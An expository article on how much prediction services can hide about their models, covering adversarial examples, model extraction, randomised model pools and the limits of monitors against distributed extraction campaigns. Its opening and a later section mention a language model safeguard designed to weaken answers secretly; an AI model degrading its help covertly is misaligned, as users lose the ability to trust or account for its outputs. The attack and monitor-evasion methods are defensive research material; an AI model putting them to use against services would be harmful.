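# How little a prediction service can reveal about its models while staying reliable

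## What a prediction service reveals and what it can hide

A prediction service takes an input from a customer, runs one or more machine-learning models on it and sends back an answer. The input may be a photograph to classify, a loan application to score or a question for a chatbot. The prediction pipeline is everything between the query and the answer: filters that reject some queries, a router that decides which model answers, the models themselves, instructions that the provider adds to the customer's text, and post-processing that trims the output. Customers usually see none of this. Providers direct some of the secrecy at attackers and some at the customers themselves. In June 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic released a language model, Claude Fable 5, with a safeguard that would weaken its answers to certain requests without telling the user. Willison (2026) quoted this plan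 from the model's documentation, and Anthropic soon dropped it.

### One query, three models

Suppose a bank pays such a service to read the handwritten digits on cheques. The provider runs three neural networks. To keep the numbers realistic, we use the three that *MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) tested on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They are a convolutional network (the usual design for images), a perceptron (a plainer design in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer) and a recurrent network (which reads the image as a sequence). These three form the pool, the set of models available to answer a query.

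The bank sends a scan of a "1". A filter checks that it is an image of the right size. The router generates a random number and, based on that number, passes the image to the perceptron. The perceptron produces ten scores, one for each digit, with the highest for "1". Post-processing discards the scores and returns the digit. Besides the digit, the bank can learn how long the reply took, how large it was and, by sending the scan again, whether the answer changes.

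The draw is the random choice of network for this one scan. The probabilities behind it, such as a third for each network, are part of the selection rule, and hiding that rule is separate from hiding the draw. Some routers make no draw. For example, a router can be a classifier that sends easy scans to the network that uses the least compute, so the same scan always goes to the same network.

The provider has four possible secrets: the draw for one query, the selection rule, the contents of the pool, and the fact that there is more than one model. It can keep any of them while revealing others. For example, it might publish all three networks and the one-third probabilities but hide the draws, or it might label every answer "model B" without explaining what model B is. Network security has a similar classification. *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (Sengupta, Chowdhary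 and colleagues, 2019) covers defences that keep changing a system's configuration so that what an attacker learned earlier becomes out of date, and it sorts them by what moves, when it moves and how. What moves corresponds to the pool; when and how correspond to the selection rule. The survey adds that a deterministic schedule eventually loses its value because an attacker with enough time learns to predict it, which is the reason for having a draw. Its scheme has no category for the existence of the pool, a secret that matters mainly to customers.

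### What attackers do with answers

A fraudster who wants the service to read a "1" as a "9" can use an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Formally, $x'$ is an adversarial example for an ordinary input $x$ if $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$ and the model misclassifies $x'$, where $D$ measures the difference between the two inputs and $\epsilon$ is a small limit. A fraudster with a copy of the network can compute whether brightening or darkening each pixel pushes the network towards a mistake, then shift every pixel a little in the harmful direction. Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati used this method to alter images against each of their three networks, then tested all three on the altered images. The table gives the percentage that each network still classified correctly.

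| Network that answers | Ordinary images | Images altered to fool the convolutional network | Images altered to fool the perceptron | Images altered to fool the recurrent network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional | 99.1 | 11.6 | 47.5 | 74.7 |
| Perceptron | 98.3 | 36.4 | 2.0 | 38.1 |
| Recurrent | 98.7 | 35.7 | 24.1 | 9.7 |

Each network does worst on the images aimed at it, but the others also make more errors on those images. An adversarial example is said to transfer when it was made for one model and also fools another. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which coined the term "adversarial examples", had already measured transfer. Images altered to fool one small digit-recognition network also fooled a network of a different size 20% of the time. Random noise about one and a half times as strong as those alterations never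 fooled the second network, and noise more than four times as strong fooled it 5% of the time. Across the paper's pairs of models, the transfer rate ranged from 2% to 87%.

Hiding models gives less protection because adversarial examples can transfer from one model to another. An attacker who cannot see the provider's networks can train a substitute, find adversarial examples for it, and send them to the service. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) gives this as a reason why a secret design adds little security. But adversarial examples don't always transfer, and an attacker can exploit that too. *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?* (2020) took four models that classify digits, all with the same architecture and training data, and looked for small changes to each of 25 images that would fool a chosen subset of the models and leave the rest correct. It found such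 changes for all 15 possible subsets. If a router picks models at random, an image like this works only when the router picks a model that the image fools. The attacker can also use such images to learn which model answered. If an image fools only the perceptron, a wrong answer shows that it came from the perceptron.

Model extraction means building a working copy of a model from its answers. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) needed only 650 queries to copy a digit classifier hosted by Amazon. Their paper, *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, lists three motives for extraction: avoiding the fee for each query, learning about private training data, and preparing to evade the model. The third motive connects extraction to evasion, because a fraudster can use a good copy to compute which pixels to shift.

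*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) uses "adaptive" to describe an attacker who has studied a particular defence and designed an attack for it. Theorists usually use the word for an attacker who chooses each query based on earlier answers. A provider should plan for an attacker who does both. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, recent methods can fool a classifier using only its answers, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. NIST also reports that researchers have often tested defences against weak attackers, and that stronger attackers have then broken them.

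### Which secrets can serve as a key

Cryptographers have a rule for this situation. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must keep protecting its users even after the enemy has stolen it. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "The enemy knows the system being used." Only the key, a small piece of information that the users can change at will, has to stay secret.

Hiding the design can still help a little. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that it gives attackers more work, since they must first figure out how the system functions. But they object to using obscurity as the main protection. A flaw exists even if nobody has described it, and a provider who counts on nobody finding it doesn't know how long it will stay hidden.

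For machine learning, Carlini and colleagues turn the rule into two tests. A secret must be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must be unable to extract it. Randomness generated anew for each answer qualifies, even if everyone knows its distribution. A fixed random vector that the provider adds to every output fails, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

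The draw in the cheque service passes both tests. Each draw applies to only one query. A fraudster who knows that the perceptron read the last scan learns nothing from this about which network will read the next, provided that the draws are independent and nobody can predict the random numbers.

An attacker can infer the selection rule by querying the service repeatedly. If the fraudster has a scan that only the perceptron misreads and sends it 1,000 times, the share of wrong answers estimates how often the service uses the perceptron. If the true share is a third, the estimate will fall within about three percentage points of that in 95 cases out of 100. Sengupta and colleagues accept this and choose their selection probabilities assuming that the attacker has already inferred them.

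The contents of the pool are worse still as a key: replacing them means training new networks, and extraction attacks exist to copy them. As for the existence of the pool, no replacement is possible once the news is out. With classifiers like these, which always give the same output for the same input, a single scan that comes back first as "1" and then as "7" is enough to give it away. (A language model that picks its words partly at random can answer the same question in two ways all by itself, so there the evidence is weaker.)

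Papers disagree about whether randomising a service's outputs is security by obscurity. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, says it is, and puts hard-to-reverse combinations of classifiers and restricted access to the model in the same category. Carlini and colleagues treat fresh randomness as a legitimate secret. The disagreement mostly disappears if defences are judged by how well they work when the attacker knows the probabilities. A defence that works only because the attacker does not know the answers are noisy relies on obscurity.

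A fixed key falls between a fresh draw and a hidden design. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) make the whole defence public except for a secret key. Such a key is easy to replace, but if it stays the same over many queries, every answer may reveal something about it. *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (2026) studies the same problem for a hidden component that compresses inputs before a predictor sees them. Accurate answers are enough to guide an attacker towards inputs where the compression loses something essential, even if the provider keeps refitting the predictor. The paper suggests adding fresh noise to the outputs and periodically replacing the component, which is close to Carlini and colleagues' two tests.

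Even a perfect key protects only what depends on it, which here is the router's choice of network. If the router chooses among the three networks with equal probability and receives the images altered to fool the perceptron, averaging that column of the table gives about 25% correct. The fraudster therefore succeeds about three times in four without being able to predict any of the router's choices.

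### Three meanings of "reliable"

A bank that calls the service reliable could mean that it is accurate, consistent or accountable, and a service can have any one of these properties without the others. Accuracy covers both ordinary inputs and attacked ones, and high accuracy on the first doesn't imply high accuracy on the second (the perceptron scored 98% and 2%). Consistency means that the same scan gets the same answer when the bank sends it again. Accountability means that the bank can find out what produced the answer.

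When the service secretly picks a network at random for each submission and does not reveal which one answered, it reads 98.7% of ordinary scans correctly. The three networks' error rates add up to 3.9%, so two submissions of the same ordinary scan will disagree at most about 1.7% of the time. Disagreement is more common on attacked scans. Among the images altered to fool the recurrent network, the convolutional network reads 75% correctly and the recurrent network 10%, so the two must disagree on at least 65% of them. The inconsistency is therefore concentrated on the cheques that people will dispute, and the bank has no way to find out which network read them.

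If the provider sends every input to the perceptron without telling the bank, the service becomes perfectly consistent. But against a fraudster who has prepared for the perceptron, it is wrong 98% of the time. It returns the same wrong digit on every retry, and the bank still does not know why.

Alternatively, the provider can keep the random draw and stamp each answer with the name and version of the network that gave it. The same fraudster's images now get the right answer one time in four, and retries give varying results, but the bank can trace every error to its source if it trusts the provider to stamp answers truthfully. The stamps reveal little about the draw, since they identify only past draws, but they help anyone trying to copy the networks one at a time by sorting the answers by network.

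Accountability is the easiest of the three to overlook, because its absence does not show up in any single answer. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, a complaint about the Anthropic safeguard, the software developer Ready (2026) writes that after a bad answer he could not tell whether the model was confused, his problem was unsolvable, or a hidden policy had intervened. Each of these calls for a different response.

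### Hidden from whom

The fraudster is one of several parties with an interest in the pipeline. A competitor wants a copy of the models and does not need any wrong answers. A network observer has no account with the service but can see the size and timing of encrypted messages on the connection. The honest user, here the bank, wants to rely on the answers. An auditor, perhaps a regulator or an academic researcher, wants to check that the provider does what it claims. Hall and colleagues add the people affected by the decisions, such as defendants in bail hearings. In the cheque service, that would be whoever wrote the cheque, who is not a customer of the provider either.

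An open service, one that sells to anyone who signs up, cannot reliably distinguish fraudsters and competitors from honest customers, so it cannot reliably give them different answers. Whatever the provider discloses to its customers, it also discloses to them. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) includes this constraint in its mathematical model. The server cannot distinguish benign users from adversarial ones, so it alters its answers for everyone. The altered answers must stay close enough to the originals to serve honest users, but they must also make any copy of the model that an adversary trains on them less accurate.

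Inspecting single queries does not help much in detecting attacks. An adversarial scan of a "1" looks like a "1", and honest customers send in creased and smudged cheques that look more unusual than the adversarial scan. NIST cites work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as building a model that resists them.

A monitor that examines many queries together does better, up to a limit. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, considers a competitor who spreads an extraction campaign over many accounts, none of them unusual by itself. Suppose that in a fraction $\pi$ of weeks, a harmless group of users sends queries with the same statistical distribution as the campaign's. A monitor that catches the campaign with probability $\beta$ also flags the harmless group with probability $\beta$, so its false-alarm rate is at least $\pi\beta$.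 If the provider tolerates a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, then $\beta \le \alpha/\pi$. For example, if the provider tolerates one false alarm per hundred weeks and a harmless group matches the campaign in one week out of five, no monitor can catch more than 5% of such campaigns.

The bound applies to campaigns that match honest traffic, and matching makes a campaign less effective. In Khilar's experiments on logs of real chatbot conversations, a monitor caught campaigns built from standard training datasets in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. Campaigns that escaped every detector gave a small student model at most 42% of the skill that a detectable campaign did. The competitor held 14% to 50% of the monitored accounts in these experiments, which made detection easier. At 2.5% or below, Khilar found no detector that caught much while keeping false alarms low. A competitor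 who relays real users' requests may be undetectable to any monitor that uses only queries.

The limit also has a computational version. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) studies defences that monitor the distribution of a client's queries. It proves that, for models that a decision tree of moderate size can compute, no efficient defence of this kind can both let honest clients use the model freely and catch extractors. The proof assumes that recovering a hidden parity rule from noisy examples, a well-studied problem, is as hard as cryptographers believe. The attack works even if the attacker chooses every query before seeing any answers.

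A monitor meant to catch model extraction can also flag auditors. Someone who audits a language model properly sends it a systematic set of test questions, perhaps from several accounts, and a competitor collecting training data does much the same. When Khilar simulated harmless groups running a standard set of mathematics questions from three or ten accounts, the monitor flagged them in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as it flagged real extraction.

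## Answering each query with a randomly chosen model

Suppose a provider has two models, A and B. For any input, an attacker can find a small change that fools A and another that fools B, but never one that fools both. If the provider always answers with A, the attacker uses the change that fools A, and the service gets 0% of attacked inputs right. The same happens with B. But if the provider flips a fair coin to choose the model for each query and hides the result, either change fools the chosen model only half the time, and accuracy under attack rises to 50%. The attacker can know both models and that the coin is fair, as long as the result of each flip stays secret.

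Security researchers call a system that keeps changing in this way a moving target defence. The assumption that no single change to an input fools both models is doubtful for real models, because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to the other.

### MTDeep as a game

MTDeep, the source of the three digit-reading networks in the cheque example, is a moving target defence for image classifiers. Sengupta and colleagues treat it as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. The provider commits to a probability of using each network. The attacker has copies of all three networks and has worked out the probabilities, but cannot see which network is drawn for each image. The attacker picks one of three attacks, each made for one network, and applies it to every image. The provider's payoff is the percentage of attacked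 images that the service reads correctly, and the attacker's is the percentage it misreads.

The first three rows below are the game's payoff table, using the accuracies already given for the cheque example. The last two rows are calculated from the first three.

| Provider's choice | Attack on the convolutional network | Attack on the perceptron | Attack on the recurrent network | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
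| Always convolutional | 11.6 | 47.5 | 74.7 | 11.6 |
| Always perceptron | 36.4 | 2.0 | 38.1 | 2.0 |
| Always recurrent | 35.7 | 24.1 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| One third each | 27.9 | 24.5 | 40.8 | 24.5 |
| Best mix | 29.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 |

To find the best mix, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities of the convolutional network, the perceptron and the recurrent network. If one attack worked better than the other two, the provider could move some weight to the networks that resist it. So a best mix that uses all three networks makes the three attacks equally good, leaving the same accuracy $v$ against each:

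$$11.63a + 36.37b + 35.72c = v$$
$$47.54a + 1.96b + 24.08c = v$$
$$74.65a + 38.10b + 9.65c = v$$

Subtracting the second and third equations from the first gives $b = 0.221a$ and $c = 2.432a$. The probabilities add up to one, so $a = 0.274$, $b = 0.060$, $c = 0.666$ and $v = 29.2$. (Sengupta and colleagues give the mix as 0.274, 0.061, 0.665, which matches up to rounding.) If the attacker targets the convolutional network 63% of the time, the perceptron 22% and the recurrent network 15%, every network reads 29.2% of the images correctly, so no other mix can guarantee the provider a higher accuracy.

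The hidden draw therefore raises accuracy under attack from 11.6% to 29.2%, and about five points of that gain come from choosing the weights well. The service still misreads about seven in ten attacked cheques. The perceptron adds little, since the other two networks reach 28.7% without it when drawn with weights of 29% and 71%.

The game also includes honest users, who send ordinary images. If nobody attacks, the provider should always use the convolutional network, which correctly classifies 99.1% of ordinary images, against 98.8% for the best mix. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves more generally that randomising over models cannot reduce the lowest achievable error on unattacked inputs. But with these networks, moving weight from the convolutional network to the recurrent one loses only 0.4 points of accuracy on ordinary images and initially gains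 24 points on attacked ones, so mixing starts to improve overall accuracy once about 1.6% of queries are attacks.

Sengupta and colleagues ran a harder test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The attacker used universal perturbations, fixed patterns that each fool one network on most images. The best mix of six networks classified 42% of the attacked photographs correctly, compared with 22% for the best single network. The best mix never used two of the six.

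They also tried MTDeep on top of adversarial training (training a network on attacked images with the correct labels), but the evidence is thin. Their text gives an error rate of about 24% for the pool, worse than the 20% of the convolutional network alone, but 24% is consistent with choosing each network equally often. From their payoff table, the best mix would have an error rate of about 16%. The column of the table that decides the comparison comes from only 20 test images. The perceptron classified 18 of them correctly and the convolutional network 16.

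### Differential immunity

To measure how much a pool can gain from a hidden draw, Sengupta and colleagues define its differential immunity. For each attack $u$, let $H_u$ be the percentage of images that the worst-hit network misreads, and $L_u$ the percentage that the least-hit network misreads. Then

$$\delta = \min_u \frac{H_u - L_u + 1}{H_u + 1}.$$

The fraction equals 1 if some network is completely immune to the attack, and it is close to 0 if a strong attack hurts every network equally. The pool's score is its lowest fraction across attacks.

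For the three digit networks, that is the attack on the convolutional network. It makes the convolutional network misread 88.37% of images and the perceptron 63.63%, so the fraction is $25.74/89.37$, or 0.29. The other two attacks score 0.47 and 0.72. The low score reflects a hard ceiling. No network reads more than 36.4% of the images made for the convolutional network, so no way of choosing among them can either. If each attack had fooled only its own target, the best mix would have reached about 69%. Transfer accounts for the whole difference between 69% and 29%, even though the three networks have very different designs. (For the six ImageNet networks, the paper gives 0.34, although its payoff table works out nearer to 0.40.)

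Differential immunity ignores every network between the best and the worst. A pool of ten networks gets a perfect score of 1 even if each attack completely fools nine of them and spares the tenth. The score also depends on the list of attacks. MTDeep's list has one attack per network, and a competent attacker would try more.

### Attacks on the pool as a whole

An attacker who has all the networks and knows their probabilities can attack their average. The method is the same as against a single network, except that the attacker averages each pixel's effect over all the networks, weighted by their probabilities, before shifting the pixel, and repeats the step several times. The attacker doesn't need to know which network will be drawn, because the attack is optimised against all of them at once.

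The same trick had already defeated a defence that randomised the image instead of the model, resizing it by a random amount and padding it with a random border. The defence's designers had tested an attack on a few fixed patterns of resizing and padding, but had dismissed an attack on the whole range as computationally impossible. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) bypassed the defence by optimising over the whole range.

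The average is a good target when the networks have similar weaknesses, but it can fail when they don't. Suppose the attacker can move an input by a distance of 1, model A makes a mistake once the input moves 0.9 to the left, and model B makes a mistake once it moves 0.9 upwards. Either move fools one model, so it succeeds half the time. The average direction is diagonal, and a diagonal step of length 1 moves the input only 0.71 to the left and 0.71 upwards, which fools neither model. A researcher who tests such a pool with this attack will overestimate its safety.

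In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proposed a well-known defence that chooses between two networks at random, with unequal weights. They trained the first network adversarially and the second on images altered to fool the first. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the pair classified 55% of the images correctly under an attack on the two networks' average, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network.

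In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) built an attack that takes the networks one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each network, it estimates the shortest step to a mistake, adds enough of that step to the change built up so far, and scales the total back to the permitted size. It keeps the result unless the pool's expected accuracy would go up. They rebuilt the pair with a small network design, and it scored 61.1% against the attack on the average but 40.7% against the new one. The single adversarially trained network scored 45.7%, though against an older attack, so the comparison is slightly unfair. But when they varied the probability of choosing each network under their own attack, the pair did best if the provider always used the first network, which removes the random choice altogether.

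Another of their tests, which bears directly on MTDeep, used three networks trained by a method designed to reduce transfer. Each network correctly classified about 87% of the images made to fool the other two, but almost none of those made to fool itself. The pool's differential immunity would be close to 0.9, and a payoff table with those entries would give about 58% accuracy for a uniform random choice among the networks. Their attack on all three together cut accuracy to 14.9%. Low transfer between attacks on single networks is evidently a poor guide to how well an attack on all of them will work, so MTDeep's 29% is best read as an upper limit.

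### When a random choice beats a fixed one

Pinot and colleagues supported their defence with a proof that, for any fixed two-class classifier, some random mixture does better under attack. The mixture combines the original classifier with a second one that performs best against the strongest attack on the first. In their small example, an attacker can successfully attack 8 points near the boundary between the classes. Retraining with a shifted boundary reduces that to 7. Using each of two boundaries half the time leaves 2 old attacks that always work and 9 attacks, 6 old and 3 new, that work half the time, for an average of 6.5 successful attacks.

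The theorem assumes that the attacker does not randomise and incurs a small penalty for altering an input, so it attacks only when that helps. The theorem guarantees only that the right second classifier exists, and training a network on the first classifier's adversarial examples might not find it.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a draw between two given models helps. They sort inputs into five groups:

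- a share $p_1$ on which the attacker can fool either model, but only with different changes;
- a share $p_2$ on which one change fools both;
- a share $p_3$ on which the attacker can fool only A;
- a share $p_4$ on which the attacker can fool only B;
- the rest, which are safe.

If the provider uses A with probability $\alpha$, an attacker who picks the best change for each input succeeds at the rate

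$$\eta(\alpha) = p_1 \max(\alpha, 1-\alpha) + p_2 + p_3\alpha + p_4(1-\alpha).$$

As a function of $\alpha$, this is two straight lines that meet at one half, so its minimum is at 0, one half or 1. With two models, the provider should therefore either flip a fair coin or always use the one that is harder to attack. If the attacker's success rates against A and B alone are $\eta_A$ and $\eta_B$, the coin is better if and only if $p_1 > |\eta_A - \eta_B|$, and the attacker then succeeds at the rate $\frac{1}{2}(\eta_A + \eta_B - p_1)$.

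Suppose the attacker can fool A on 50% of inputs and B on 60%, and that on 30% of inputs the attacker can fool either model but no single change fools both. Choosing between the models with a coin flip cuts the attacker's success to 40%, compared with 50% if the provider always uses A. If that 30% were only 8%, the attacker would succeed 51% of the time against the coin flip, so the provider would do better always using A. In the opening example all three numbers are 100%, so the attacker's success is 50%. This also explains what went wrong with the 2020 defence. An attacker can always fool its second network, so the two success rates are far apart, and the uneven weights that its designers used can never be the unique best choice.

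With three models, there are only ten mixes to consider: one model alone, two models half and half, all three equally, or one model half the time and the others a quarter each. MTDeep's mix of 0.274, 0.061 and 0.665 is not among them because MTDeep's attacker uses the same attack on every image. An attacker who applied all three attacks to each image, tried the results on private copies of the networks and sent the most effective one would do at least as well.

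A random draw from a larger pool never does worse under attack than the pool's worst member, a guarantee that does not hold for averaging the models' outputs. If an attacker succeeds at rate $\eta$ against each of the pool's $M$ models, the draw can lower that rate to $\eta/M$ at best. For example, if an attacker can always fool any one of three networks, drawing among them gives at most 67% accuracy under attack, and only if no single change to an input ever fools two of them.

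Real pools fall far short of this limit. Dbouk and Shanbhag designed a training method for random pools and tested it on CIFAR-10 with their strong attack. Five small networks reached 47.4%, compared with 42.0% for one adversarially trained network of the same kind, while the formula would allow up to 88%. Five networks trained separately, without the special method, already reached 45.8%. Saving computation is a more practical reason to choose at random. With four networks in the pool, a random choice came within about half a point of a system that averages all four, and used a quarter of the computation per query.

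*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) extended the condition to any number of models. It defines an input's "matching penny gap" as the total probability of the models the attacker could fool individually, minus the largest total probability of models the attacker can fool with a single change. (The name refers to the game of matching pennies, in which a player whose choice the opponent can predict always loses.) The attacker's success rate against the mixture is then the average success rate against its members minus the average gap. In the opening example, the gap is $1 - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$.

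They also proved that, for every random mixture of two-class classifiers, some fixed rule that combines the same classifiers does at least as well under attack. This seems to contradict Pinot and colleagues.

The opening example shows how both can be true. Suppose the models sort cheques into "genuine" and "forged", and the provider runs both and answers "genuine" if either of them does. An attacker can fool only one model at a time, so this fixed rule gets every genuine cheque right and every forged one wrong. If half the cheques are genuine, it scores 50%, the same as the coin. If the classes are unequal, the provider can favour the larger one and beat the coin. Pinot and colleagues compare a mixture with the single classifier it started from, whereas this rule is a new classifier that neither A nor B could match alone, though it requires running both models on every query.

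With more than two classes, the argument for a fixed rule gets weaker. Suppose A and B read digits, and the attacker chooses which wrong digit the fooled model returns. If the provider sees a "1" from A and a "7" from B, a fixed rule that looks only at the two answers must prefer one. If the rule always gets true 1s right, it must get true 7s wrong when it sees this pair. The rule can therefore get at most one of the ten digits right under every attack. With all digits equally common, it scores at most 10%, while a coin flip between the models still scores 50%. (A fixed rule that also looked at the image could do better.) Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) used graph theory to study problems with more than two classes in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, and according to their abstract, randomisation can play a crucial role there.

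### Trying again

These figures are averages over single attempts, but a fraudster may need only one success. If an image fools the networks that answer a fraction $p$ of queries, and the service makes a fresh draw each time, the chance of at least one wrong answer in $k$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^k$. An image that fools only MTDeep's convolutional network succeeds with probability 0.274 on one attempt, about 0.80 within five and about 0.96 within ten. An image that fools only the recurrent network, which answers two thirds of queries, succeeds within two attempts 89% of the time.

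A weak network matters more when a fraudster can repeat a query. The perceptron answers only 6% of queries, so its weakness does little harm against a single attempt. But the attack made for it fools it on 98% of images, and a fraudster who can resend an image 50 times will reach the perceptron with probability 0.96. With unlimited attempts, the service is at best as strong as its weakest network, however rarely the router picks it, and can be weaker because the fraudster can target whichever network is easiest to fool on each image. A provider that expects persistent attackers should therefore drop the perceptron, even though this makes the service half a point worse against single attempts.

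Gnecco Heredia and colleagues state that they study the long-run average. They mention other work in which an attacker gets $N$ independent attempts and needs only one error. That attacker can exploit any input on which the service is sometimes wrong. In the opening example, the coin flip raised the service's chance of being right from 0 to 50%, but its chance of being right on all of five attempts is only about 3%.

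*Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022) simulates a similar setup. In each round, the provider picks a CIFAR-10 network at random, and the attacker changes an image by one step using the gradient (the direction of change that most increases the network's error) of the network that answered. The attacker wins if a network answers wrongly within 20 rounds.

| Networks in the pool | Average rounds until the attacker won |
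| --- | --- |
| One ordinary network | 2.2 to 2.4 |
| Three ordinary networks of different designs | 4.6 |
| One adversarially trained network | 8.1 to 8.5 |
| One ordinary and one adversarially trained, same design | 5.5 to 5.8 |
| Three adversarially trained networks of different designs | 9.7 |

Choosing a model at random gave the provider one or two extra rounds. Adding an ordinary network to an adversarially trained one left the provider worse off, as one would expect if a pool is only as strong as its weakest model. The averages leave out games that the attacker lost, so they understate how long the stronger pools lasted.

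Ahmed and colleagues blame similar gradients, because a step computed for one network also works well against the next. They compared changes across two network designs and found similarities from 0.83 to 0.97, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. They used only one image per setting, so this is suggestive at best, but it fits the ceiling on MTDeep. They propose training the networks to have different gradients. Dbouk and Shanbhag's 14.9% is a reason for caution about that proposal, because different gradients also make the attack on the average look weaker than a good attack would be.

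### Fixing the draw with a secret key

One way to keep users from gaining anything by resending an identical image file is to always send that file to the same network. The provider uses a secret key to compute a keyed hash of each image, a number that anyone with the key can recompute but that looks random to everyone else. The provider scales this number to between 0 and 1 and uses it in place of a random draw. The image goes to the convolutional network if the number is below 0.274, to the perceptron if it is between 0.274 and 0.335, and to the recurrent network if it is higher.

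Choosing the model with a keyed hash of the file helps honest users. With a fresh draw for each query at MTDeep's best mix, up to 1.1% of ordinary scans would get different answers if the bank sent them twice, and the bank's staff might have to read each of those cheques by hand. With a keyed hash, the bank always gets the same answer for the same file, and the provider can recompute later which network read it. However, a second scan of the same cheque is a new file, so it gets a new draw.

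The fraudster can exploit this by changing one pixel by one shade of grey, which produces an unrelated hash and leaves the image just as deceptive. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has hundreds of such variants, and submitting five of them helps the fraudster about as much as five retries did before. The provider could round the pixel values before hashing, but the attacks on MTDeep shift each pixel by up to 30% of its range, which leaves plenty of room for larger variations.

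Worse, with a keyed hash, a variant that works once works every time until the provider changes the key, so a fraudster can test an image, keep it and sell it with a guarantee. With fresh draws, an image that fools only the convolutional network fails on 73% of its later uses. The keyed hash is therefore a good choice if the main worry is inconsistent answers. If the main worry is persistent fraud, it is a poor choice unless the provider also limits how many near-identical images an account can send.

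*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general way to turn a classifier that adds random noise to its input into a deterministic one while keeping its performance. The method does not deal with random choice among models.

### Morphence and replacing the pool

A provider can also move the target by replacing the models themselves. Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Morphence*, start from one trained network, the base network, and make a pool of ten from it in three steps:

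1. They add random noise to the base network's weights, differently for each copy.
2. They retrain each copy on its own transformed version of the training images, for example rotated or shifted. This repairs the damage from the noise and makes the copies less alike. If a copy does not recover its accuracy, they start it again with less noise.
3. They train some of the copies adversarially, five out of ten for MNIST and eight or nine for CIFAR-10. The others stay as they are, because adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

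For each query, Morphence runs all ten networks and returns the answer of the most confident one. After a set number of queries, called the query budget, it discards this pool of networks and switches to a new one prepared in advance. Amich and Eshete used a budget of 1,000, which divided their 5,000 test images among five pools.

The most-confident rule does not choose a network at random. While a pool is in use, the same image always gets the same answer from the same network, so the ten networks and the rule together are one larger classifier. Morphence hides which network answered, but this adds no randomness. An attacker who finds an image that fools the classifier can reuse it until the pool expires. The rule can also be riskier than a random draw. If one of the ten networks is wrong about an image and more confident than the other nine, Morphence is wrong every time, whereas a uniform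 draw would be wrong one time in ten. Morphence uses randomness when it creates the pool, so its protection depends on keeping the networks' weights secret.

The table gives the percentage of images each system classified correctly, for the CIFAR-10 pool with nine adversarially trained networks. FGSM is the one-step attack used against MTDeep. C&W searches for a very small change that is just enough to fool its target. SPSA sends many variations of an image and uses only the answers to find which direction of change helps the attack. In the last two rows, the attacker built a copy of the target by model extraction and then attacked the copy.

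| Attack | MNIST: undefended | MNIST: adversarially trained | MNIST: Morphence | CIFAR-10: undefended | CIFAR-10: adversarially trained | CIFAR-10: Morphence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.7 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 83.6 | 75.4 | 82.7 |
| FGSM | 10.0 | 42.4 | 71.4 | 20.0 | 36.6 | 38.8 |
| C&W | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 40.9 |
| SPSA | 29.0 | 59.4 | 97.8 | 39.0 | 59.1 | 62.8 |
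| FGSM on a copy | 40.3 | 72.8 | 74.1 | 17.0 | 39.3 | 40.8 |
| C&W on a copy | 97.0 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 51.4 | 54.7 | 55.0 |

The jump from 0% to 97.8% against C&W is the most striking result but probably the least informative. For FGSM and C&W, the attacker had full access to the base network, which is not in the pool, and nobody attacked the pool's ten networks directly. C&W changes an image just enough to fool one particular network, so its images rarely fool another. In the last row, even the undefended MNIST network was 97.0% accurate on C&W images made for a copy. The 97.8% therefore shows that the pool differs from the base network, but not how well the pool would resist an attacker who had access to it.

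The last three rows are a fairer test because the attacker worked from the answers of the system under attack. Morphence beats adversarial training by 38 points against SPSA on MNIST, but by only 0.2 to 3.8 points in the other five comparisons. Its advantage is clearer on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, where adversarial training lowers a single network's accuracy by eight points and Morphence's by one. However, the provider has to run ten networks on every query.

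Amich and Eshete also tested whether replacing the pool stops old attacks from working. They used SPSA to find images that fooled the first pool and sent the same images to the four later ones. On MNIST, 87% of them no longer worked. On CIFAR-10, only 21% stopped working, so an attacker could reuse about four in five. Every pool is built from the same base network, and retraining makes the copies only slightly different. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the transfer of FGSM images between copies from 95% to 86%.

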